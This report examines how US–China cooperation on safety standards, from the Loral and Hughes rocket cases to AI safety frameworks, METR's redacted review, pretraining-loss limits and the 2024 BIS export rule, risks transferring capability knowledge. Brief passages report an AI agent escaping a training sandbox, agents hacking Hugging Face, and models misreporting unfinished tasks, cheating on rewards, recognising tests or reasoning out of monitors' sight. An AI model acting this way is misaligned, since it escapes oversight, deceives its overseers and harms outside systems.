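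On 10 May Loral faxed the main part of a roughly 200-page report to the Chinese company without prior US government review. The report covered possible causes and recommended better quality control, tougher tests of electronic equipment, and backup components so that one failure would not destroy a rocket. Some of it concerned safety in the ordinary sense, since the committee worried about the risk to people near the launch site.

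The Chinese engineers ran the tests and dropped their original explanation. By October they had traced the crash to deteriorating wire connections in a power amplifier, one of the places the committee had suggested.

The Defense Department concluded that the committee had very likely led China to the true cause. In a 1998 review, several US agencies concluded more cautiously that China "may" have discovered the cause more quickly because of the report. They were most concerned that Chinese engineers had seen how Western specialists diagnose a failure and could use the same approach on any rocket or missile.

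#### Hughes and the nose cone

Hughes investigated the two earlier failures and blamed the fairing, the nose covering that protects a satellite during launch. The 27 people it assigned to investigate the 1992 explosion spent more than 20 days in meetings with Chinese officials. According to the Cox Committee, Hughes gave China enough engineering information to identify and fix weaknesses in the fairing. Hughes also helped correct Chinese models of the forces that act on a rocket in flight.

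Hughes said that US officials had approved its disclosures, but the records support this only in part. A Defense Department monitor attended the meetings after the 1992 failure, but he doubted that he had approved the disclosures and had no authority to extend the company's licence. In 1995 a Commerce Department official approved the release of information about the fairing because he thought the fairing was part of the satellite. It was part of the rocket, which came under different rules, and he later admitted the mistake.

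US agencies disagreed about the military value of this help, but they agreed that any improvement would be in reliability, not range or accuracy. China's deployed missiles did not use fairings, though the committee's technical adviser thought the knowledge could help with future missiles that carried several warheads. China denied gaining any such benefit. It said its fairing design was already mature and that it still used the same type on other rockets, without reinforcement and with complete success.

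#### Penalties and results

The Defense Department said that Loral and Hughes had committed a serious violation by providing a "defense service" without a licence. The government's case did not depend on proof that China had built a better missile. Loral replied that its staff had acted in good faith and that any harm to American interests appeared minimal. Hughes concluded that its employees on the review committee had made no unauthorised export.

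Both companies settled without a trial. The Congressional Research Service's *China*, a chronology of the affair, lists a $20 million settlement with Loral in 2002. Hecker gives the fine as $14 million, and the other $6 million appears to be money Loral agreed to spend on complying with export rules. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed to a $32 million penalty in 2003. The settlements do not establish how much China gained.

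After the three failures, China reported 28 successful launches in a row, according to the Congressional Research Service. A run that long would occur only about 5% of the time if each launch had a 10% chance of failing (0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.05), and about 24% of the time if the chance were 5%. Chinese rockets therefore probably became more reliable, but the launch record isn't enough to determine whether American advice, China's own repairs or pressure from insurers caused the improvement.

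### Diagnosing a rival's system and codifying common practice

Codifying a practice starts from what all the parties already know, but everything the rocket reviewers contributed was new to the Chinese engineers. The reviewers began with a fault that the engineers had misunderstood, studied one particular design, applied experience that the engineers lacked, and told them where to look.

The form of the help made little difference in the Loral case. Much of it reached China as a faxed document. Even without tacit knowledge, a document can be very valuable to a rival if an expert wrote it about the rival's own problem. By contrast, a general rule that rocket makers should test their electronics under realistic conditions would have taught China almost nothing.

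The diagnosis also improved the rocket as a whole, since a launcher that fails less often is more useful as well as safer for people living nearby. AI developers would face the same problem if they helped a rival investigate a failure. Suppose a Chinese company's model keeps reporting that it has finished tasks when it hasn't. If American engineers studied the company's training data and found that it rewarded convincing reports instead of finished work, their advice would make the model more honest but also much more useful.

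Incident reporting therefore needs a clear limit. A rival learns little from a record of what happened, but after a serious incident governments may want specialists from both countries to investigate the cause together. The US Air Force's handbook for monitors at foreign satellite launches warned that technology transfer was most likely after a crash, because both sides want explanations and ask technical questions. A shared standard could leave the search for causes to the developer and its own government, and require a separate decision before any foreign specialist joins.

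The Hughes case shows why the people who make that decision need technical knowledge. An official released information about a rocket because he mistook its nose cone for part of the satellite. An AI system's safety features are harder to distinguish from its general abilities than a nose cone is from a satellite.

### Does a harmless text also make nobody safer?

The nuclear cases suggest that if complex safety measures depend on tacit knowledge, a written standard that contains none will reveal little capability knowledge but may also do little good. China's safeguards system grew out of long visits and training courses rather than a rulebook, and Russia needed years of joint work to secure its nuclear material.

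The early PALs are an exception. The Soviet Union had excellent weapons engineers, who could work from a public description of the idea. How much a text helps depends on both its content and the reader's skill. A standard that specifies what to achieve can therefore be useful to a capable developer even if it does not explain how.

Brandt and Hecker describe workshops on nuclear terrorism and related dangers that specialists from Stanford and China held between 2014 and 2020. American institutions had become more worried about accidentally transferring technology, so the organisers largely avoided discussing how to build security devices and focused instead on which threats were realistic and what a security system would have to do about them. They reasoned that China could by then build any devices it considered essential. Hecker thinks the work led Chinese specialists to take nuclear terrorism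 more seriously, though he has no measurement of how much safer it made China.

China's record in civil aviation and nuclear power also suggests that it can use shared safety practices to improve safety. Ding told Schmidt Sciences, a research funder, that China has achieved a "remarkable safety record" in both industries and often leads the world on their safety measures. Both industries have detailed international standards, but China also received a lot of direct help, including from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so its record doesn't show what the written standards would have achieved alone.

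The trade-off is therefore most severe for countries that lack the skill to apply a general rule. It should be milder for China's leading AI developers, which can work out most of a general testing procedure themselves. Smaller developers and countries new to the field may need practical training as well, and governments would have to judge the risks of that training separately from those of the standard.

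Even a skilled developer may do the minimum if a standard is vague. The Soviet Union had good reason to make effective locks because it wanted to control its own warheads, but an AI company under commercial pressure may prefer a cheap test that its model will pass. In that case the developer already knows enough, so sharing more technical detail would not help unless someone also checks the results.

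### How far the analogy with AI holds

RAND cites American cooperation with the Soviet Union on permissive action links (PALs) as a reason to consider keeping a competitor's AI safe. The comparison of motives is reasonable, but AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that affect how much a safety measure reveals about capabilities.

Many AI safety methods also make a system more capable, as human feedback did for GPT-3. In this respect the rocket cases are a better guide than the nuclear lock cases, because making a rocket more reliable also makes it a better rocket, while adding a lock to a nuclear weapon does not make its explosion larger.

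Software is also easier to copy than hardware. A description of a complex PAL is of limited use without people who know how to build one, but a developer can hand over a working AI testing tool as a file. The file may include design choices that took its developers years of experience to make, and the recipient can run it without understanding them. Ding's claim that complex technologies need close cooperation may be less true of AI. If so, a standard that came with reference software could transfer much more knowledge than the text alone.

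A nuclear secret could remain valuable for decades, whereas a rival may rediscover an AI technique within months. China, for example, has not carried out a full nuclear test since 1996, and Hecker thinks its limited test data still restrict the warheads it can field.

Nuclear weapons laboratories were closed institutions, and their scientists had to build trust from almost nothing. American and Chinese AI researchers already exchange ordinary knowledge without help from governments. But private companies now hold the most valuable knowledge, and they have commercial reasons to keep it from each other as well as from China. Governments owned the technology in Ding's cases, so those cases offer little guidance on what private companies would agree to share.

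## What existing AI standards and safety frameworks disclose

Published AI standards set out what an organisation must decide, check and record, and contain almost nothing about how to build a model. They are much closer to a general rule that rocket makers should test their electronics than to Loral's report on one failed rocket. Companies are more guarded about the evidence behind their safety claims, and two cases from late 2026 show how hard it is to decide what to withhold.

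### Management and risk standards

American and Chinese delegates both take part in the ISO and IEC committee on AI, which produced the management-system standard ISO/IEC 42001. An organisation that follows it writes an AI policy, makes named people responsible, assesses risks and effects on the public, keeps records, audits itself and corrects the faults it finds. The committee's ISO/IEC 23894 applies ISO's general risk-management method to AI. Users identify risks, estimate how likely and how serious they are, decide which they can accept and treat the rest.

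ISO/IEC 42001 comes closest to trade secrets in its provisions on data, under which a developer should document where its data came from and how it checks their quality. A company could comply with a record that lists web pages, licensed books and computer code, along with its method for removing duplicates. The standard recommends no particular mixture or filter, so a rival who reads it learns nothing about what makes one company's data better than another's. The company's own records might reveal a great deal, but only the company and its certifying auditor need to see them.

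National frameworks are just as general. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework into the functions govern, map, measure and manage. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee issued in 2024, separates risks in the technology itself from risks in its use and lists countermeasures for both.

| Text | What it asks for | Detail | Help in building a model |
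|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Policies, responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, audits | Lists controls but no engineering methods | None |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | A repeated cycle of finding and treating risks | General guidance | None |
| NIST framework | Governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks | Desired outcomes, with methods left to the user | None |
| China's framework | Countermeasures to listed risks | Short descriptions | Very little |
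| Company safety frameworks | Tests for dangerous abilities, thresholds, responses | Thresholds in some detail, tests in outline | Little, though they show what a company worries about |

### Company safety frameworks

Safety frameworks cover the most capable models, so they come closer to sensitive subjects. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, companies use these frameworks to name in advance the abilities that would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

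Chinese developers have begun to use a similar structure. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, published a framework with "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" that give early warning. Anthropic's framework also has early-warning thresholds. Two governments could adopt this structure as a standard without either learning a training method from it. Chinese and American developers may not run equally demanding tests, even if their frameworks are similar.

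A threshold can be public even when the test behind it is sensitive. The Frontier Model Forum describes a simulation in which novices attempt the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without. Suppose 10% succeed without the model and 25% with it. Publishing the two totals would show that the model helps. Publishing the success rate for every step would also show where novices usually get stuck and which obstacles the model removes, and someone planning an attack would want to know that. A rival couldn't learn from either set of figures how the developer gave the model its ability.

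### Four topics for shared protocols

Bucknall and colleagues discuss four topics on which rivals might jointly write protocols. They say explicitly that a laboratory's actual security measures must stay confidential. Most of the other exclusions below follow from how a rival or attacker could use the information.

| Topic | What rivals can write openly | What must stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Abilities to test for, thresholds, required responses | Sensitive test questions with answers, unpublished elicitation methods |
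| Incident reporting | Definition of an incident, severity levels, deadlines, recipients | Instructions for repeating an attack, details of the model's training |
| Security of model weights | Required level of protection, interfaces for security hardware, methods of verification | A laboratory's actual defences and their weaknesses |
| Joint scientific reviews | Summaries of published research and of disagreements about it | Unpublished results that authors know from their own work |

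Bucknall and colleagues think governments have a role in setting the criteria for judging safety frameworks and making sure companies keep their promises. Thirteen more developers agreed to publish frameworks by the French AI summit of February 2025. Common criteria would make those frameworks easier to compare. For example, they might require each one to state what the company will do if a model crosses a threshold before its safeguards are ready.

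Public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, so they miss failures that companies keep to themselves. A common definition of an incident would let each country collect confidential reports in a comparable form, even if it never shared them. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped a training sandbox, an isolated environment for running software. Even an account this short records the type of failure and the response. A shared report can leave out the escape route, which a rival would need to repeat the attack.

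Weight security is the most awkward topic, because the United States accuses Chinese companies of copying American models. A standard could still specify how software communicates with a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that protects cryptographic keys. It could also describe how an outside inspector can check a laboratory's protection without access to the weights. Bucknall and colleagues mention nuclear safeguards inspections as a precedent. They also mention research on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing anything else.

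Publishing such a standard need not help a thief, since good cryptography stays secure even when everyone knows the design, as long as the key is secret. But much of a laboratory's security does depend on hiding the details, because knowing its staff routines, network layouts and unfixed flaws would help an intruder. The standard should therefore state what kind of attacker the defences have to stop, and let each laboratory choose its defences and keep them secret.

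The last topic, joint scientific reviews, has the strongest record of cooperation. In May 2024, a UK government-led effort produced the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, now known as the International AI Safety Report. Bucknall and colleagues count 30 participating countries, including the United States and China, plus the European Union and the United Nations. A review of published research reveals few secrets, although its choice of which findings to trust may save a less experienced reader time. It could also help people drafting standards, because if American and Chinese scientists jointly describe a testing practice as established, a negotiator has good evidence that both sides already know it. That evidence would be weaker if governments pressed the scientists to change their conclusions, a danger Bucknall and colleagues also raise.

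### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

A general rule such as "measure how much AI speeds up AI research" can be public, but checking whether a company has crossed a threshold requires far more sensitive information. METR needed such information for its 2026 assessment of Anthropic. According to a list that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic gave METR several kinds of internal data and let it interview staff. A rival would learn something different from each kind of data.

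| Evidence METR saw | What a rival might infer from it |
|---|---|
| Computing power used in each area of training | Where extra chips bring the best return |
| Measurements from initial training and reinforcement learning | Which stage of training is producing the gains |
| Analyses of how much AI speeds up research | Which research tasks to automate first |
| Forecasts of a future model's results | How large the next improvement may be |
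| Test scores of unreleased models | How far ahead Anthropic is, but not how it got there |

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. The redactions covered most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and Anthropic described them as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing information it had agreed to protect.

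Not everything that Anthropic removed is publicly known, but Mowshowitz reports that it included the analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might stop progress from speeding up further. A rival could use this to decide which problems to work on. The public version centres on Anthropic's scores on a capability index, including scores for unreleased models. Anthropic revealed roughly how capable its systems were but withheld more of the explanation, the part that could help someone catch up.

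Some of the information Anthropic kept private would have been of almost no use to a rival. Its public risk report of August 2026 described a significant speedup from AI that had not reached a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a commentator's account (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That correction matters to readers who want to know whether Anthropic is close to a threshold.

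A report can also depend on undisclosed evidence even when nothing in it is redacted. METR had no specific redactions to comment on in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. Anthropic's report still relied substantially on internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR read a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions, access that ordinary readers did not have.

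Rival governments that exchanged only conclusions could also state how far each conclusion depends on withheld evidence. A short conclusion can still leave out real doubt about what that evidence means. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about what it meant.

### Text prediction as a yardstick

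OpenAI made the opposite choice later that month and published figures that laboratories usually keep secret. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers compare their models by how well they predict text and agree on common limits based on this and other measurements. Developers would promise not to pass a limit until they understood their models' behaviour better and had better tools to monitor it.

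The measurement comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. Developers take N pieces of text that the model has not seen and record the probability pᵢ that it gave to each correct piece. The score is

L = −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ

This score is the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. OpenAI's scores on a sample of its own code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. If the logarithms are natural, the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct piece rose from about 37% to 47%.

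Pachocki conceded that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify this. On 4 December Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with his own company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which called OpenAI's disclosure a valuable contribution and noted that laboratories rarely share such data. Within hours, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 published a detailed account, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), which lists the scores of three unreleased Anthropic models.

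#### What the figures tell a rival

A rival can use the figures to estimate how far the American companies' unreleased models are ahead of their public ones. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's best unreleased model scored 186.3 in November on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best public model. Anthropic's unreleased models had gained 10.5 points since August, or 3.5 a month, so the difference represents about two months of progress. OpenAI's best unreleased model had a loss of 0.732, 0.029 lower than Astra's. At OpenAI's recent rate of improvement, that is also about two months of progress. Estimates of China's lag that compare only public models omit this lead, though Chinese laboratories may have unreleased models too.

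The curves also suggest where progress has come from. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the improvement in that period came from later stages of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data and found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

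The graph might lead a rival that had given up on better pretraining to try again, but it doesn't show which data, design or training settings produced the gains. The graph might also be misleading. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of unseen text is small, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of the measurement.

The most useful disclosure for a rival short of chips may have come from Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect. He said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less. About 32,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. The remark suggests that better methods can make up for smaller training runs, though it doesn't reveal the methods. Kaplan also stressed that computing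 power is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it, according to 机器之心.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which models count as frontier models. A rule based on computing power alone could miss some of the most capable ones. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold to 10²⁵. Learning that highly capable models can fall below the threshold might encourage a rival, but regulators also needed to know it because it showed a gap in the rule.

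#### Anthropic's objections

Kaplan thinks pretraining loss is an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. His first objection is that it doesn't capture the effect of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and can add a lot of ability. The figures 机器之心 gives for four OpenAI models illustrate the problem.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
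|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet show the same pattern, with almost identical losses but capability scores of 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

Developers could also manipulate the measure with little harm to their business, because customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss. They might change how training slows down at the end or add a second training objective, which could make text prediction look worse without weakening the finished product. By contrast, to look weak on a broad test of the finished model, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

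Finally, Kaplan objects that limiting pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic scored four recent models for misaligned behaviour in automated audits, where a lower score is better. The score fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the model with the weakest pretraining, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the one with the strongest. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that models with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor.

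These objections to whether the limit would work lead Kaplan to propose a broader set of measures. Pretraining loss would remain an early warning, alongside tests of the finished model's general ability and its capacity to evade monitoring. Developers would also track how much AI speeds up their research and how much people remain involved.

#### Checking a limit without publishing the curve

A common limit doesn't require every developer to publish its scores, because an evaluator could measure each model and report only whether it is above or below the limit. This would hide the trend in scores, how far ahead any unreleased model is, and when pretraining began to improve.

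Mowshowitz points out that scores depend on the training data and on the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into pieces, so one company's 0.7 may not mean the same as another's. Anthropic's latest scores are near 0.23 and OpenAI's are near 0.75, but this doesn't show that Anthropic's models predict text three times as well. To compare models fairly, an evaluator would need to use the same text and the same unit, such as loss per character, for every company. A standard could specify both without describing anyone's training method.

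### Are texts that are safe to share too general to help?

The objection that a text with no secrets in it can't make a powerful model safer has some merit. A company can keep excellent records under ISO/IEC 42001 and still release a dangerous model, because the standard covers the company's routines and sets no limit on what a model can do. Developers usually choose the thresholds and tests in their own safety frameworks, so they can choose ones that their models will pass.

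However, proposals can be vague for reasons other than secrecy. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI supported Pachocki's idea on 30 November, but as Constantin notes, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that ignored it. Specifying these details would make the proposal much stronger without teaching a rival how to build anything. Governments and companies may have political or commercial reasons to leave them out, but the risk of transferring capability knowledge doesn't justify the omission.

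Precision also doesn't guarantee that a rule will work. The legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations is exact and easy to publish, yet most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below it. A vaguer rule requiring tests of any model that matches the best on the market might have covered more of them.

The trade-off between usefulness and disclosure arises in practice when someone has to check for cheating. To catch a developer that manipulates its pretraining loss, an evaluator would have to examine the training settings and objectives, which are capability knowledge. The inspection rules can be public, but the settings must not reach the rival state. Safety therefore depends more on who may see the evidence than on how much the standard discloses.

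Most evidence that frameworks change what developers do comes from individual episodes. Anthropic published a risk report and let METR compare it with a private version, which led to public criticism of how the company had described its progress. OpenAI reported its pause in September and said it came "at a real competitive cost". 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks before pretraining the company's next frontier model. METR's review shows that outside scrutiny can correct the public account of a risk. OpenAI and Anthropic each chose to pause or delay on their own, so those decisions are weak evidence of what a common standard would achieve, especially one that Chinese developers also had to follow.

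Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to its staff's. This could make a general standard much more effective, because the evaluators can test unreleased models and see evidence that the public can't. Embedding evaluators would be harder to arrange between rival states. METR, for example, is American, and a Chinese company would have as much reason to keep its training data from METR as Anthropic has to keep its own from competitors. Each country could appoint its own evaluators and exchange only their conclusions, but each government would have to decide whether to believe the other's conclusions.

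## What governments have allowed to be shared

The US government has had to decide how much American companies may tell Chinese ones when they write standards together. In 2024 it adopted a permissive rule for low-level technology because it thought keeping Americans out of standards committees would do more damage than sharing the technology. In direct talks on AI, the United States and China have announced a channel for reporting incidents and a few general principles, none of which requires either side to explain how its systems work.

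### From the Huawei listing to the 2024 rule

On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations to which exports of controlled goods and technology need a licence. Under American export rules, a company can export technical knowledge just by explaining it in a meeting. Huawei's engineers sat on the committees writing standards for 5G mobile networks, so an American engineer who explained a proposal there risked breaking the law.

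The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, took five years to settle the problem. It describes the process in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal. Within a week of Huawei's listing, BIS issued a temporary licence that let American companies help develop 5G standards in recognised bodies where Huawei also took part. It later extended the licence to 13 August 2020. In June 2020, before the licence expired, BIS published a rule that let companies release some low-level technology and software to Huawei and its listed affiliates in standards organisations.

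The June 2020 rule covered only Huawei, but other companies on the Entity List attended standards meetings too. American companies weren't sure what they could say in front of them, and some stopped sharing information. Standards bodies began to see the United States as a poor place to hold meetings.

In September 2022 BIS extended the permission to every organisation it had listed under section 744.11, the main provision for entities that act against US security or foreign policy interests. The permission still didn't apply to more than 400 other entities that BIS had listed under different provisions since June 2020, so companies had to keep checking who was at each meeting and which provision applied to them. One organisation told BIS that its lawyers would probably keep it out of any meeting that a listed company might attend.

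The rule of 18 July 2024 removed the need for these checks by exempting the activity itself, whoever takes part.

| Step | Who could hear an American contribution | What the contribution could include |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary licence, May 2019 | Huawei and its listed affiliates | What 5G standards work required |
| Rule of June 2020 | Huawei and its listed affiliates | Some low-level technology and software |
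| Rule of September 2022 | Everyone listed under section 744.11 | Low-level technology and software, and some encryption |
| Rule of July 2024 | Anyone | The same as in 2022 |

### What the 2024 rule frees

The exemption applies to a "standards-related activity", which means developing, adopting or applying a standard. This includes drafting, revising, interpreting and implementing a standard, as well as conformity assessment, which means checking whether a product meets the standard. The rule defines a standard much as the IEC does.

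Technology or software that a company releases during such an activity falls outside the export rules if it meets two conditions:

1. It belongs to a low level of control. It may be "EAR99", the label for items that the export rules cover but the Commerce Control List does not name. Alternatively, BIS may control it only for anti-terrorism reasons, or it may be one of several specified kinds of encryption technology and software.
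2. The standard is already public, or the participants intend to publish it.

More sensitive items remain export-controlled even when every committee member wants to discuss them. The law firm Wiley writes in *Commerce Department Removes Key Export Control Barriers for U.S. Industry Participants* (2024) that the rule does not affect military technical data, which fall under separate regulations.

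The second condition assumes there is little point in controlling what everyone will soon be able to read. Published information was already outside the export rules, and the exemption extends similar treatment to the drafting stage. Many standards bodies charge for their documents or restrict them to members, which BIS accepts as publication if any interested person can pay the fee and join. A confidential protocol between two companies or two governments would not qualify.

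However, the condition applies to the standard, not to each remark engineers make while drafting it. If an engineer explains a method that the committee leaves out of the final text, the explanation is still exempt, even though the public will never read it. BIS therefore accepts that a rival's delegates will hear more than the standard contains, as long as the extra information is low-level.

The exemption goes even further by including conformity assessment, because checking compliance can reveal more about a product than the standard does. Commenters described "plugfests", where competing companies privately test whether their unreleased products work together and exchange just enough information to find out why they don't. They asked BIS to clarify that testing after a standard is published is also exempt, and BIS did.

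BIS also removed a phrase that had limited the exemption to standards "with which compliance is not mandatory". Several commenters had pointed out that voluntary standards can later become law, as some international aircraft standards have. A government might likewise make a shared AI safety standard a condition for releasing a model.

The exemption does not cover every conversation among experts. Some organisations asked BIS to include members' discussions of industry trends and emerging problems. BIS declined to exempt everything standards bodies do, reasoning that the activities that mattered were already exempt or had never been under the export rules. A general US–China dialogue on AI risk would therefore not qualify just because its participants also write standards.

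BIS issued the text as an interim final rule, which took effect immediately, and accepted comments until 16 September 2024. Unlike the temporary licence of 2019, the rule stays in force until BIS amends or withdraws it. Export rules have changed often, so a company that wanted to rely on the exemption in late 2026 would need to check the current text of section 734.10.

### Applying the rule to an AI safety standard

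Suppose an international committee is drafting a public standard for testing AI models, and one of its members is a Chinese company on the Entity List. An American developer proposes a general testing procedure and shares a short program that calculates the margin of error in test scores. If the program is EAR99, the contribution meets both conditions, so the developer needs no licence.

The committee then turns to the security of model weights, and an American chip company offers the production drawings of an advanced AI chip to explain a protective feature. The United States controls such technology for reasons beyond anti-terrorism, so the contribution fails the first condition. The company needs a licence before it shows the drawings, even though the committee plans to publish the standard.

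An unpublished elicitation method is harder to classify. The Commerce Control List mostly covers goods, materials, and related software and technology, and it has no general entry for ways of prompting a language model. The method would probably count as EAR99, in which case the developer could lawfully explain it to the whole committee, including the Chinese company.

Export law therefore gives little protection to the knowledge that makes a detailed testing standard sensitive. BIS classifies technology using a list that was not designed to cover a few sentences that make any model perform better. Protection would have to come from the developer, which has commercial reasons to keep the method secret, or from the government's instructions to its delegates.

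### Why BIS accepted the risk

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that the security threat from giving up American participation and leadership in standards "far outweighs the risks" of releasing low-level technology to listed companies. It expected that if Americans stayed away, standards work would continue, foreign companies would write the technical requirements, and American manufacturers would have to redesign their products to meet them. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Major Update to U.S. Leadership* (2024) repeats this reasoning and adds that the rule continues to prevent harmful transfers of technology.

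BIS heard some arguments about safety. One commenter warned that if standards bodies shut out listed companies, many of them large, those companies might keep to themselves any security flaws they discovered in widely used hardware and software. BIS gave the example of civil aviation, where the American and Russian aviation authorities both belong to the International Civil Aviation Organization. The United States restricts exports to Russia much more tightly than to most countries, yet BIS called American participation in the organization crucial, partly for air safety.

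Almost all objections to the earlier rules came from people who wanted more freedom to share. BIS summarised nine comments on the 2022 rule, and none of the commenters asked for tighter limits. One proposed extending the permission to more parties but excluding a group of countries that includes those under US embargo. The 2024 exemption does not exclude that group, so on this point it is more permissive than the commenter proposed.

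The record is therefore one-sided. Companies and standards bodies could describe from experience what they lost by staying silent, but nobody, including BIS, published an estimate of what Huawei or any other listed company had learned from American contributions. The rule is good evidence of what American officials considered tolerable in 2024, but it doesn't show that they were right.

BIS's reasoning also fits telecoms better than AI. A phone has to follow the same standard as the network it connects to, so a company that ignores a 5G standard can't sell its products. But an American model and a Chinese model can follow different safety rules and still both work. An American developer that stays out of an AI safety committee might lose influence, but it would not immediately lose its market, so the case for accepting some leakage is weaker. On the other hand, BIS was considering trade and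 leadership, and gave no weight to the accidents that a common AI standard might prevent.

### The first talks on AI

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about US restrictions on their industry. The two sides issued no joint statement, and neither committed to disclosing any information.

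On 16 November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This outcome-based rule doesn't define control or provide for inspection, so each government could agree to it without describing its command systems or the AI in them. For the same reason, neither can tell whether the other is following it.

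President Donald Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it, according to Lim and Kok (2026) in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that they also signed nothing on AI guardrails.

### The September 2026 agreement

In the next round, on 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Bessent wanted the two leading AI powers to move from secrecy towards more transparency. The negotiators kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

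China's commerce ministry called the New York discussion the first dialogue on AI within regular US-China trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). This setting limits what either side is likely to learn, because economic officials can agree on a telephone line or a list of topics, but few of them could explain how to train a model. The risk of transferring capability knowledge would rise if later sessions included engineers from the laboratories.

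Xi then paid a state visit to Washington. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to establish an AI dialogue on risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in November 2026 and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that the two militaries planned a memorandum on crisis communications, and that some experts valued the working groups even though the summit had produced no major breakthrough.

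The two governments describe the agreement in different terms. The White House said the leaders had agreed to speak of "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference could affect which incidents the channel covers. Bessent has spoken of serious incidents involving a country's super intelligence models, while the Chinese wording could include an accident with a much simpler system, such as software that controls a power grid.

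### What an incident alert would reveal

Neither government has published the rules of the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert. The published texts do not require either side to report any particular event.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face. If the attack had spread to Chinese computers, Beijing might have mistaken it for an American government operation. A useful alert could have been short, including only when the attack began, whom to call, and the facts that the agents came from a company's test and that no government had ordered the attack. China would not have learned from it how OpenAI trained the agents or how they got out.

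Even an alert this short shows what the sender's systems can do. A rival that hears of several hundred agents working together on an attack learns that this is possible, which might encourage it to try. In the Hugging Face case, the press reported the number of agents, so an official alert would have added little. An alert about an incident that a company had kept quiet would reveal more.

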